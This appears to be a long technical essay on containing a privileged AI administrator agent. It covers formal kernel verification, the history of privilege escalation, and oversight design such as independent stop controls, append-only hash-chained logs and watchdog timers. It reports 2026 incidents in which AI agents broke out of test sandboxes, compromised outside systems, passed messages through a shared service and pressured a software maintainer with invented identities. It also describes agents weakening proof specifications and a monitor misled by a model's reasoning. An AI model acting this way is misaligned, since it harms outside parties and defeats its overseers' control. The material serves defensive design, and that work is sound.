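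This theorem has the strictest conditions. NICTA, the Australian research organisation behind seL4, stated in 2013 slides that the theorem covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C but not timing channels. The theorem holds only if devices do not access memory directly (DMA) or deliver interrupts to programs. Murray and colleagues used a fixed timetable to share the processor between partitions, so that one partition's workload could not affect when another ran.

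An ordinary server does not meet these conditions because its network cards and disks rely on both DMA and interrupts. A fixed timetable would also prevent an agent from shifting processor time between partitions as demand changed. The theorem suits a dedicated machine, perhaps one that holds signing keys, much better than the machines that run the booking service.

### The assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the project's other documentation set out what people still have to take on trust or check in some other way:

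- Hardware: the processor works as its manual describes, and nobody tampers with it. Physical attacks like TEE.fail violate this assumption.
- Low-level code: the assembly language is correct, and so is the code that manages the processor's caches. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains the proofs, acknowledges that faults may remain here, although people have reviewed the code thoroughly.
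- Boot code: the code that starts the kernel leaves it in a correct state. In 2009 this was about 1,200 lines.
- Device access: no device uses DMA to overwrite memory that belongs to the kernel or to another component.
- Initial rights: the capabilities that programs receive at startup match the policy.
- Timing: the confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, which seL4 says engineers have to deal with empirically.

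The company has the most control over device access and initial rights. A program that controls a device with unrestricted DMA could change the kernel's memory without making a system call, so theorems about system calls would not rule this out. The company should keep such devices away from the agent or use hardware that limits which memory each device can access.

According to the seL4 project, some properties are not available on every platform and in every configuration. A company that relies on processor budgets should check whether the proofs cover its configuration, because not every version of seL4 has all the proofs.

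### Three places for the agent

The theorems were meant to cover programs like an agent that runs above the kernel with limited capabilities. They hold even if the agent is hostile, as long as their assumptions hold. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) recommends a formally verified hypervisor beneath powerful AI models for similar reasons.

The agent could instead be the first program to run. When seL4 starts, it gives that program capabilities for all the memory and devices the kernel doesn't reserve. If the agent then calls the kernel to delete the monitor's thread, a correct kernel deletes it. The integrity theorem still holds but no longer protects the monitor, because the policy gives the agent authority over everything. Klein and colleagues write that whichever program decides how to allocate memory remains part of the trusted computing base, even though it runs outside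 the kernel.

To fix this, a small startup program should distribute the capabilities according to a written plan, so that the agent receives only those the plan assigns to it. According to seL4, a system can be set up at boot so that it provably conforms to such a plan. People must write or at least approve the plan, because an agent that could edit it could give itself every capability after the next restart.

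In the third arrangement, the agent writes updates to the kernel. A proof covers only one version of the code, so every update needs a new proof. The agent can write that too, and nobody has to trust the agent if a separate program checks the proof. *LARK* (2026) uses this approach for AI-written programs that run on graphics processors (also called kernels, but unrelated to operating system kernels). The task determines the theorem before anyone sees the code, so a mistake by the agent can make the proof fail but can't produce a certificate for a different theorem. People still have to trust the formal specification, because an agent writes it for each task.

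For an operating system kernel, the procedure might work like this:

1. People choose the theorem, including the specification, the security properties and the model of the hardware, and store it where the agent can't edit it.
2. The agent submits the new kernel and a proof.
3. On a machine the agent doesn't administer, a proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the chosen theorem without additional assumptions.
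4. An installer, also outside the agent's control, installs exactly the version that passed.

The first step matters because agents do change specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that agents helping to verify a small kernel called xv6 would alter a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until it was vacuous. They showed no sign of malice, and keeping specifications and proofs in separate files helped. A weak specification for one function does no lasting damage if the final theorem still follows, but nothing in the proof prevents an agent from weakening the final theorem itself.

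An optimisation or a bug fix can go through this procedure without anyone reading the code. A new feature usually changes the specification, so people have to review that change.

| Place of the agent | Functional correctness | Integrity and authority confinement | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the kernel, with limited rights | Protects the kernel from the agent | Protects other components, if the policy meets the conditions | Protects secrets, except through timing, if the stricter conditions hold |
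| First program, with all rights | Protects the kernel's own operation, but not the monitor | Gives no useful limit | Gives no useful limit |
| Author of updates | Needs a new proof for each version | Needs a new proof for each version | Needs a new proof for each version |

### Thompson's compiler

The 2009 proof was about C code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained why reading the source code is not enough. He described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both of these behaviours into any new version of itself. Its author can then remove both from the source, and every later version built with the compiler will still contain them.

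This problem matters more now that AI agents write system software on a large scale. In *OSFoundry* (2026), agents generated a complete operating system from specifications, then added a graphical interface and several optimisations. The project relied on tests and reviews and did not attempt formal proofs. If an agent also runs the servers that compile such code, people could approve every line and still install software that differs from what they approved. An ordinary compiler bug could have the same result.

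The most direct way to avoid trusting the compiler is to prove the theorem about the machine code. For seL4, Trustworthy Systems reports that an automatic tool verifies the output of the compiler and linker at moderate levels of optimisation. If a compiler inserted a trap, its machine code would fail this check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich went further and proved their theorem about the bytes of the finished kernel, so they didn't need to trust any of the tools that built it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for an ordinary Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V design that xv6 uses but far more common.

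Another answer is diverse compilation, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s to test a compiler against its own source code:

1. An independent second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code.
2. The resulting compiler compiles the same source code again.
3. Someone compares the final result, byte by byte, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

If the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler and compilation is repeatable, the two results should be identical. The test can miss a trap that both compilers contain, so two compilers written by one agent would be a poor choice. Diverse compilation also shows only that a compiler matches its source code, which could still contain mistakes.

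A proof about machine code requires trust in the proof checker instead of the compiler, and the checker is itself a compiled program. But the checker can be small enough that people can examine it closely, or write a second one independently and compare the results. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) describes how the core of Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of logic. Klein and colleagues note that their proof assistant can export its proofs for a small separate checker.

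After finishing their proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent convert it to Lean, another proof assistant. The conversion exposed a mistake in the Lean version of the processor model, which evaluated "and" and "or" incorrectly. The mistake came from the tool that generated the model, so a second version of a proof can uncover errors outside the proof checker as well.

### The falling cost of proof

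Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make verification mainstream, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and so makes a model's hallucinations harmless. Models already write some such proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that models in a 2025 project proved 38% of a sample of existing theorems about a verified file system. It also describes AI-written proofs of previously unproved statements about a compiler.

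*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) also applies AI to seL4's own theorems. A language model suggests the next step of a proof, and ordinary software repairs faulty suggestions. The system then ranks the remaining partial proofs by the probability the model assigns them and continues with the highest-ranked.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a much larger project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned these tests into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes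 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The theorems assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found. The proofs are much stronger evidence than fuzz testing, but they don't cover functions that the tests never call, and a library can still return a wrong answer without crashing.

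The xv6 proof is closer to what an agent's privileged layer needs. xv6 is a small Unix-like system for teaching, and its authors didn't design it for verification. The comparison with seL4 shows how much has changed:

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, with two researchers directing AI agents |
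| What the theorem is about | C source code | Machine code |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |

The baseline of twenty person-years makes the reduction look larger than it should, because it includes work on tools that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years. The reduction is large even compared with six, but the work still required experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sent the agents 6,058 prompts, totaling about 160,000 words, and made the main design decisions themselves.

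Maintaining proofs also takes less work than it used to, which matters more if an agent writes updates. Any change to xv6's source code can move instructions and addresses throughout the machine code, which breaks many proofs. Each time this happened, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, so a company could wait for a new proof before installing a kernel fix, at least for a kernel of this size.

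The project also tested some of the assumptions that earlier proofs had made. It found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One kernel bug, in the boot code, would have made the kernel fail on hardware that followed the official specification. The emulator on which people had tested xv6 started with a different setting from the one in that specification. The researchers also found and corrected a bug in the official processor model. But a theorem about hardware is only as reliable as the model of that hardware, and a physical chip may have faults that no model includes.

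The xv6 proof shows that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory, but it leaves out two properties that matter for the booking cluster. It doesn't cover liveness, the property that a program keeps making progress, so it would still hold for a kernel that stopped running the monitor. It also doesn't cover noninterference, so it doesn't rule out information leaks from one process to another.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

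As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove takes more of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the xv6 project supports their view.

Near the end of that project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the finished parts, expecting to hear that everything was done. The agent replied that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was unfinished. The theorem was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The proof checker had correctly accepted the proof, which did establish the theorem as written. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

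Reading only the final theorem is more manageable, but still a lot of work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count 4,627 lines of definitions behind their theorem about the system's console output, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines in total, so reviewers can skip nearly all of them. Reviewers also need to know which axioms the proof uses, because a proof checker will accept a conclusion that somebody has assumed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use a separate command to list the axioms.

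Experts can miss gaps in the verification work they publish. Gunton examined a verification of components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and described limitations its developers knew about and other gaps found later. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer should therefore ask to see the theorem that was proved and its assumptions.

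A meaningful theorem with no gaps can still prove that a kernel enforces a policy nobody wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a translation problem. People express what they want in ordinary language, N, and a monitor or kernel enforces a formal policy, P. The translation is correct if N and P allow the same actions in every state the system can reach.

Suppose the booking company wants to prevent the agent from stopping the monitor, and its formal policy gives the agent no capability for the monitor's thread. The policy matches the company's intention in most states, but if the agent can switch off the machine, the policy allows an action the company wanted to prevent. seL4 would enforce the policy perfectly, and every theorem would still hold after the monitor had stopped.

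No program can reliably check this kind of agreement in general, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* breaks the difficulty into three research problems:

- Grounding: the formal policy needs definitions for everything the intention refers to, such as which data are sensitive and which sites the company trusts.
- Checkability: even with those definitions, a check that compares N with P can make mistakes. Restricting how people write N, or what P can express, might make such checks reliable enough to be useful.
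- Synthesis: a program that translates N into P should come with a limit on how far the two can differ, and it has to update P as the task changes.

Current systems usually use a language model for the translation and don't validate the result. A verified monitor would then enforce whatever the model wrote. If the agent's own model does the translation, the agent can indirectly set its own limits.

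For the simpler rules that protect oversight, people can write P themselves, without an automatic translator, and compare it with N by listing every way the monitor could stop. The most likely mistake is leaving something off the list, which the proof checker can't detect.

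## What the history of privilege escalation shows

Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than were granted. An ordinary user who becomes root on a Linux machine has escalated, and so has a program in a container that gains control of the host. Fifty years of published cases are a good guide to what people miss when they try to list every way past a boundary.

For someone designing a boundary, knowing which assumption failed in a privilege escalation is more useful than knowing the technique, because techniques go out of date but the same few assumptions keep failing. Reports of these cases usually concentrate on the technique.

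| Assumption | How it could fail in the booking cluster |
|---|---|
| The code that checks requests has no exploitable flaw | A kernel bug lets a program in one container control the whole machine |
| A privileged program uses its rights only for its own purpose | A backup program overwrites the audit log because a user's request named that file |
| A narrow right is as narrow as it sounds | The right to start programs brings the rights of every account a program can run under |
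| Every path to a resource passes a check | The agent has no internet access, but a service it can reach has |
| The privileged software is what its makers wrote | A kernel update contains a hidden way in |
| The boundary exists | Everyone believes a network rule is active, and it isn't |

### Multics

In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated the security of Multics for the US Air Force. Multics was a shared computer system whose designers had planned from 1965 for users with conflicting interests, and it was the most secure operating system industry offered. The evaluation found exploitable flaws, but looking back in *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) thought it mattered far more that they had been able to plant one of their own.

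Security evaluators put a trap door, a hidden way around the protection, into the development system at MIT to see whether the manufacturer, Honeywell, would notice. Honeywell distributed it, and the evaluators confirmed that it had reached a machine at the Pentagon. Their published report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error message. The trap door was harmless, though changing one instruction would have activated it. The same evaluation gave Ken Thompson the idea for his compiler trap door.

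Karger and Schell also got past the system's auditing. Multics recorded when each file last changed, and they altered those records after installing their code. They had practised on a duplicate machine first, so a detection system on the real one would have had only one anomaly to notice and little time to report it. They recommend testing detection systems against a prepared attacker who erases evidence, because replaying recordings of old attacks doesn't test for this. The booking cluster's agent could practise the same way, because its job includes making copies of machines.

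Multics had almost no buffer overflows because of two design choices. These flaws, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, were among the most common causes of break-ins in 2002. Multics' programming language required a maximum length for every piece of text, and its hardware prevented data from being run as code.

Even so, Karger and Schell had concluded in 1974 that Multics needed rebuilding around a small, verifiable security kernel before it faced professional attackers. A project to do this began, but the Air Force ordered it to stop in August 1976. Meanwhile, systems grew. The most privileged part of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. In 2002, one security add-on for Linux and its example policy were together roughly estimated at more than 2.5 times that size, not counting the Linux kernel.

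### Setuid programs and the divided root

Unix has a way to let ordinary users do a few things that normally require root's rights. If an administrator marks a program as "setuid", it runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. For example, users can't write to the password file themselves, but they can change their passwords through a setuid program that belongs to root. This arrangement depends on the program using root's rights only to change passwords. But the user who starts the program supplies much of its input, so the program may be vulnerable to the confused-deputy problem.

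A careful setuid program gives up its extra rights as soon as it can. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) explained why this often went wrong. A Unix process has a real user identity (who started it), an effective one (whose rights it is using) and a saved one (which it may switch back to). The system calls that change these identities behaved differently on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD, and their effect also depended on the identities the process already had. A programmer could believe that a program had permanently given up root's rights when its saved identity was still root. Chen and colleagues built formal models of what each kernel did and found that the manuals were sometimes wrong too. They advised programmers to check the identities after every change.

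The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. Removing its administrator role achieves little if it still has a token or a running program that can restore the role.

Linux's developers tried to make root less dangerous by dividing its powers among a few dozen flags called "POSIX capabilities". *CAP_SYS_ADMIN: the new root* (Kerrisk, 2012) describes how one flag came to cover much of what root used to. Developers who added a privileged feature to the kernel had to choose which flag would control it, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the flag for general system administration, was nearly always a defensible choice. By 2012, more than a third of the kernel's flag checks were for CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and a program that held it was often close to being root.

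A "cluster maintenance" role for an agent could also grow without anyone planning it, through one reasonable exception after another, so a company needs to review what the role currently permits as well as who has it.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant machines, is the best-known success. Its server needs root's rights to check passwords and to start a session for whichever user logs in. It also has to process data from strangers before it knows who they are, so a flaw in almost any part of it could give a stranger full control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the server in two:

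1. A privileged process, which they called the monitor, starts an unprivileged process for each connection.
2. The unprivileged process handles the network traffic. When it needs something that only root can do, such as checking a password, it asks the monitor.
3. The monitor accepts a short list of requests, and only those that make sense at that stage of the login.
4. After a successful login, a process with that user's rights takes over.

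Splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts let about two-thirds of its code run without root's rights. Provos and colleagues reviewed earlier flaws in OpenSSH and concluded that the split would have contained several of them. The flaws would still have existed, but an attacker who exploited one would have gained control of only a process with almost no rights.

Privilege separation can't contain a flaw in the privileged part. In 2024 the security company Qualys reported such a flaw, which could give a remote attacker root privileges. Two decades of use therefore support the limited conclusion that separation works about as well as the privileged part is written, which is a good reason to keep that part small.

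Microsoft's credential proxy for its Azure agent follows the same pattern, with the agent as the unprivileged process. The pattern suits an agent that needs only a few kinds of privileged request. Checking a password is a narrow request, but "run this command on that server" would give the agent most of the access that the separation was meant to withhold.

### Containers and hypervisors

Containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel is a flaw in the isolation of every container. Three such flaws became public in spring 2026. Techzine reports that the first, Copy Fail, allowed programs to escape from containers in Kubernetes clusters. It led researchers to a related flaw, and a further variant, Fragnesia, followed soon after organisations had installed their patches. The OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that AI tools discovered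 Fragnesia, which let ordinary users become root on all major versions of Linux.

A hypervisor is a smaller target because each virtual machine brings its own kernel. But it often has to imitate devices such as disks and network cards, using code that reads whatever the virtual machine sends. In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in code that several hypervisor platforms used to imitate a floppy disk drive. Hardly any customers wanted a floppy drive, but a virtual machine could still reach the code. Removing unused devices would have been safer than assuming that nobody would try them.

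### Three disclosures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had acted against outside systems or people during cybersecurity tests. All three organisations had deliberately switched off some of the models' usual safeguards.

The most serious incident was the one at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around network restrictions by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents started as confined workloads and ended up in the privileged position that the booking company deliberately gives its agent.

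*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two failures besides incomplete mediation. Agents could write to the shared service as well as read from it, so agents in separate test runs used it to exchange messages. Access meant for fetching packages also allowed arbitrary requests, much as CAP_SYS_ADMIN grants more than its name suggests. SecurityWeek adds that a known Linux kernel flaw let agents act outside a container.

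OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. After an outage in early July, its security team blocked a known escalation route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By July 8 the agents had got back online by another route. The team had fixed particular flaws but kept what made them useful, a shared service with internet access that every sandbox could reach.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and assumed they would use it only for the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, but in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

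Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which the boundary didn't exist. Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had left it open. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

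| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access that people intended | Software packages only | Open | None |
| Internet access the agents had | Open, after they exploited flaws | Open | Open, by mistake |
| Assumption that failed | Every path to the internet passes a check | Agents will use their access only for the task | The boundary exists |
| Discovery | One team saw signs in late May, and a security alert led to the investigation in July | Security monitoring noticed unusual traffic within about three days | Anthropic's own searches, up to about seven months later |

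### Broken isolation and excessive permission

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the OpenAI case a containment failure and the AISI case an authority failure. The two call for largely different remedies. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and fewer shared services. Neither would have helped AISI, because its sandbox was never attacked. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time they grant it. Anthropic's case fits neither label well. Testing the environment from inside before the first run would have revealed the open connection.

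Whether a case counts as escalation also depends on whose boundary we consider. The agents at AISI gained no rights over AISI's systems, but for the maintainer of the software project, the case was an attempted escalation by a stranger, and only human judgement stopped it.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation. But it later found that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs of a real target, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. More accurate instructions might therefore not have stopped it, but Anthropic believes that closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents.

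The Mythos 5 run is also relevant to using models as monitors. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one type that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

At all three organisations, some agents faced tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. AISI had worded some tasks so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Anthropic says it had never before tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had both mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

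Administrators regularly face such tasks. If the booking service fails and the repair needs a right that the agent lacks, the agent has no permitted way to reach its goal. Strict limits on its rights will make this more common, so the agent also needs an acceptable way to give up, such as handing the problem to a person. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. This training should make escalation attempts rarer, but the limits still have to hold when it fails.

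### Why these cases don't give a rate

Comparing rates across the reports reveals very little about the models, because the two groups of runs differed in almost everything, including the task and the access. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 0.004%. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second.

AISI's figure is hard to interpret even on its own. It covers seven models, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

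Many incidents probably never enter the record. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed its own case. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A much wider search scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but it doesn't cover companies that haven't searched.

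Successful boundaries are even harder to count, because a sandbox that stops an attack may leave only a refused request in a log that nobody reads. And if no attack takes place, as with AISI's sandbox, the lack of a breach is weak evidence that the sandbox is strong.

Counts of kernel flaws have a similar problem. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman of about 500 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws) per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and over 1,500 in version 7.2. The Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) points out that these are flaws developers fixed in each release, many of them old, so the rise doesn't mean the kernel has become less secure.

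The definition of a CVE is also broad. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that any weakness affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability qualifies, so many bug fixes receive a CVE number. SecurityWeek reports that the US government's list of flaws known to have been used by attackers contained just over two dozen for the Linux kernel in 2026. That number is probably too low, because it leaves out attacks that nobody detected. The true number of flaws that attackers could use lies between the two counts, and until recently nobody had a good way to estimate it.

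The record does show recurring causes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examined eleven attacks on AI agents and found uncontrolled information flows in all of them, excessive permissions in at least six and incomplete mediation in three. The attacks were chosen as examples, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each cause is, but all three causes were familiar long before AI agents.

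### The falling price of a kernel flaw

Companies that rely on containers know that the Linux kernel has flaws. They accept the risk because they assume that finding a new flaw and turning it into a working attack takes scarce experts a long time, so only valuable targets are worth the effort. That assumption was reasonable for human attackers, but it is now much weaker.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary Linux user gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reported that the system identified 1,724 flaws in total, so it turned 55% of them into working attacks.

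That percentage weakens a common reason for dismissing long lists of flaws, that most of them are theoretical. The percentage doesn't apply to CVEs in general, because OpenAI was searching for serious flaws. The price excludes the work of building the system, and OpenAI hadn't released the model that did the searching. No machine uses every part of the kernel, so a particular server will be open to only some of the 948, though an attacker needs only one.

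The age of code is poor evidence that it is safe. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found flaws between ten and 27 years old. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 23 years, although experts could read the code and OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security.

An agent on the machine is also better placed than most human attackers because it can already run programs there. OpenAI's incident suggests that an agent doesn't need a hostile aim, since the agents involved were trying to pass a test and many already had the answer.

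### Repair

The same skill also helps defenders. OpenAI's run generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws. In an earlier effort, *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. By June 2026, they had found hundreds of problems and merged dozens of patches.

The difference between hundreds and dozens is partly due to timing, but also to a shift in the work towards checking findings and patches. The models produced many false alarms, so the engineers checked every finding by hand before passing it to a project's maintainers. Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, also warns that real flaws must be separated from false alarms. OpenAI's later method partly addresses this problem, because a working attack is strong evidence that a flaw is real. Somebody still has to make sure that the patch is correct and doesn't break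 anything else.

The patch then has to be installed on the machines. Kernel developers published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026, and Jan Schaumann of the internet company Akamai argued that reviewing each one was becoming impractical. He suggested updating every machine weekly as one alternative, but acknowledged that large organisations have slow testing procedures and contracts to respect. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

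A simple calculation illustrates how thorough repair has to be. Suppose a kernel has N usable flaws and an agent has a probability p of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1 and 1,000 flaws, success is practically certain. If repairs remove 99% of the flaws, ten remain, and the chance is still 65%. It falls to 10% only when a single flaw remains. These numbers are invented, and real searches aren't independent. If defenders search with models as good as the agent's, they will tend to fix the flaws it would have found, which lowers p as well as N. Defenders could therefore eventually gain the advantage if they search first and developers don't add flaws as fast as others remove them.

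For the booking cluster, the delay before an update matters more than the final balance. An agent that administers the machines usually installs their updates too, so it decides how long each flaw stays open. It doesn't have to search for flaws, because published fixes reveal what is wrong with any machine that hasn't received them. The company should have a separate system install kernel updates, and use attestation to check which version each machine is running. It could also put the monitor behind a layer small enough to verify, as Karger and Schell wanted for Multics. The monitor's safety then wouldn't depend on the company patching a 40-million-line kernel before the agent finds a flaw in it.

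## Keeping the stop control, the log and the keys out of the agent's reach

If a separate system installs the updates, the agent can't leave known flaws open. But the booking cluster's agent doesn't need a flaw to disable the stop control. Its job includes switching off machines, so it can switch off the one that runs the control. The company has to keep the stop control, the audit log and the keys that control the agent's permissions where the agent's ordinary rights don't give it access.

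### Four oversight functions and one condition

People who oversee an agent need to see what it does, stop it, withdraw its rights, and restore or replace it afterwards. These functions depend on things an administrator normally manages.

| Function | What it needs | A dependence on the agent that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A source of records, a way to send them, storage, and someone to read them | The agent configures which events the cluster records |
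| Stop | A working path to the machines that run the agent, and the right to halt everything it started | The operator logs in through a service that the agent maintains |
| Withdraw rights | Control over whatever issues and checks permissions | The agent has created accounts that nobody else knows about |
| Restore | Clean copies of software and data, and people who can use them without the agent | The agent decides how long to keep backups |

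A function is independent of the agent if the agent doesn't allocate, schedule or permit anything the function needs. Indirect needs count too. Let D be everything the function depends on, including whatever those things depend on in turn. Let A be everything the agent controls, or could gain control of by using its rights. The condition is:

D ∩ A = ∅

A single shared dependency is enough to break this separation. Suppose the operator can reach the stop control only through the company's login service, and the agent renews that service's security certificates. If the agent misses a renewal, the operator can't log in to stop it, even without an attack. Enclaves don't solve this availability problem either.

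Stopping an agent ends its processes but leaves its credentials working, so a sub-agent or a scheduled job can go on using them. Withdrawing its rights makes the credentials useless, but the agent keeps running with whatever it has already read. An operator will usually want to do both, and should confirm the result at the services that receive the agent's requests, because Li and colleagues found that a coding agent's stop command could report success while the process kept running.

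### Logs that somebody else writes

Coding agents write their own audit logs, so the services that receive an agent's requests should send their records to a server the agent doesn't administer. That server should be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones.

A hash chain makes tampering visible if someone gets past that restriction. For each entry eᵢ, the server computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

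hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An intruder who controlled the whole server could recompute the chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another place. Anyone can then check the log against that copy to see whether someone has changed entries or cut off the end.

The chain protects only entries that reach the log. If the agent can turn off recording at a service, the log will be authentic but incomplete. Numbering each service's entries exposes gaps, and a regular "nothing to report" entry distinguishes a service with no activity from one that has stopped recording. The agent could also hide an important entry among millions of others, so each sender needs a limit on its entries and its own reserved space.

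Somebody also has to read the log, and its volume will push companies towards using a model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that audits should not depend on the model under review. A second copy of the same model is a poor auditor because it may accept the same mistaken account of events, much as one of Anthropic's monitors did in the Mythos 5 case.

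### Watchdog timers and management processors

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts the machine if software stops resetting it. Engineers use it to recover from software crashes, but using it for oversight requires two changes. Normally the operating system resets the counter, so an agent that controls the operating system can shut down the monitor and keep resetting the counter. Each reset should instead require a signed message from the monitor, which takes a slightly more capable device than an ordinary timer. A restart may also bring the agent back, so when the counter runs out, the machine should stay off or start without the agent.

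Most servers also have a management processor, a small separate computer on the main circuit board with its own memory and software, and often its own network port. It keeps working when the main processor crashes, and it can cut the power or install a new operating system. It is a natural place for a stop control because the server's kernel doesn't schedule it.

A server's management processor may be no more independent of the agent than the server itself. Administrators use management processors for routine repairs, so a company that gives an agent this work will probably give the agent the password. On many servers, the main operating system can also send the management processor commands through an internal connection. A separate management network is out of the agent's reach only if the agent doesn't configure the equipment that carries it.

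Management processors can have flaws, and anyone who exploits one gains control beneath the kernel. By adding a management processor, the company may create a more powerful target than the one it wanted to protect. A remotely controlled power socket is less risky because it does little more than turn a server on and off, so it needs far less code, but it can't show an operator what the agent was doing. The company should block every connection from the agent's machines to whichever device it chooses, because a flaw is much harder to exploit if the agent can't send the device anything.

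### Root keys and backups

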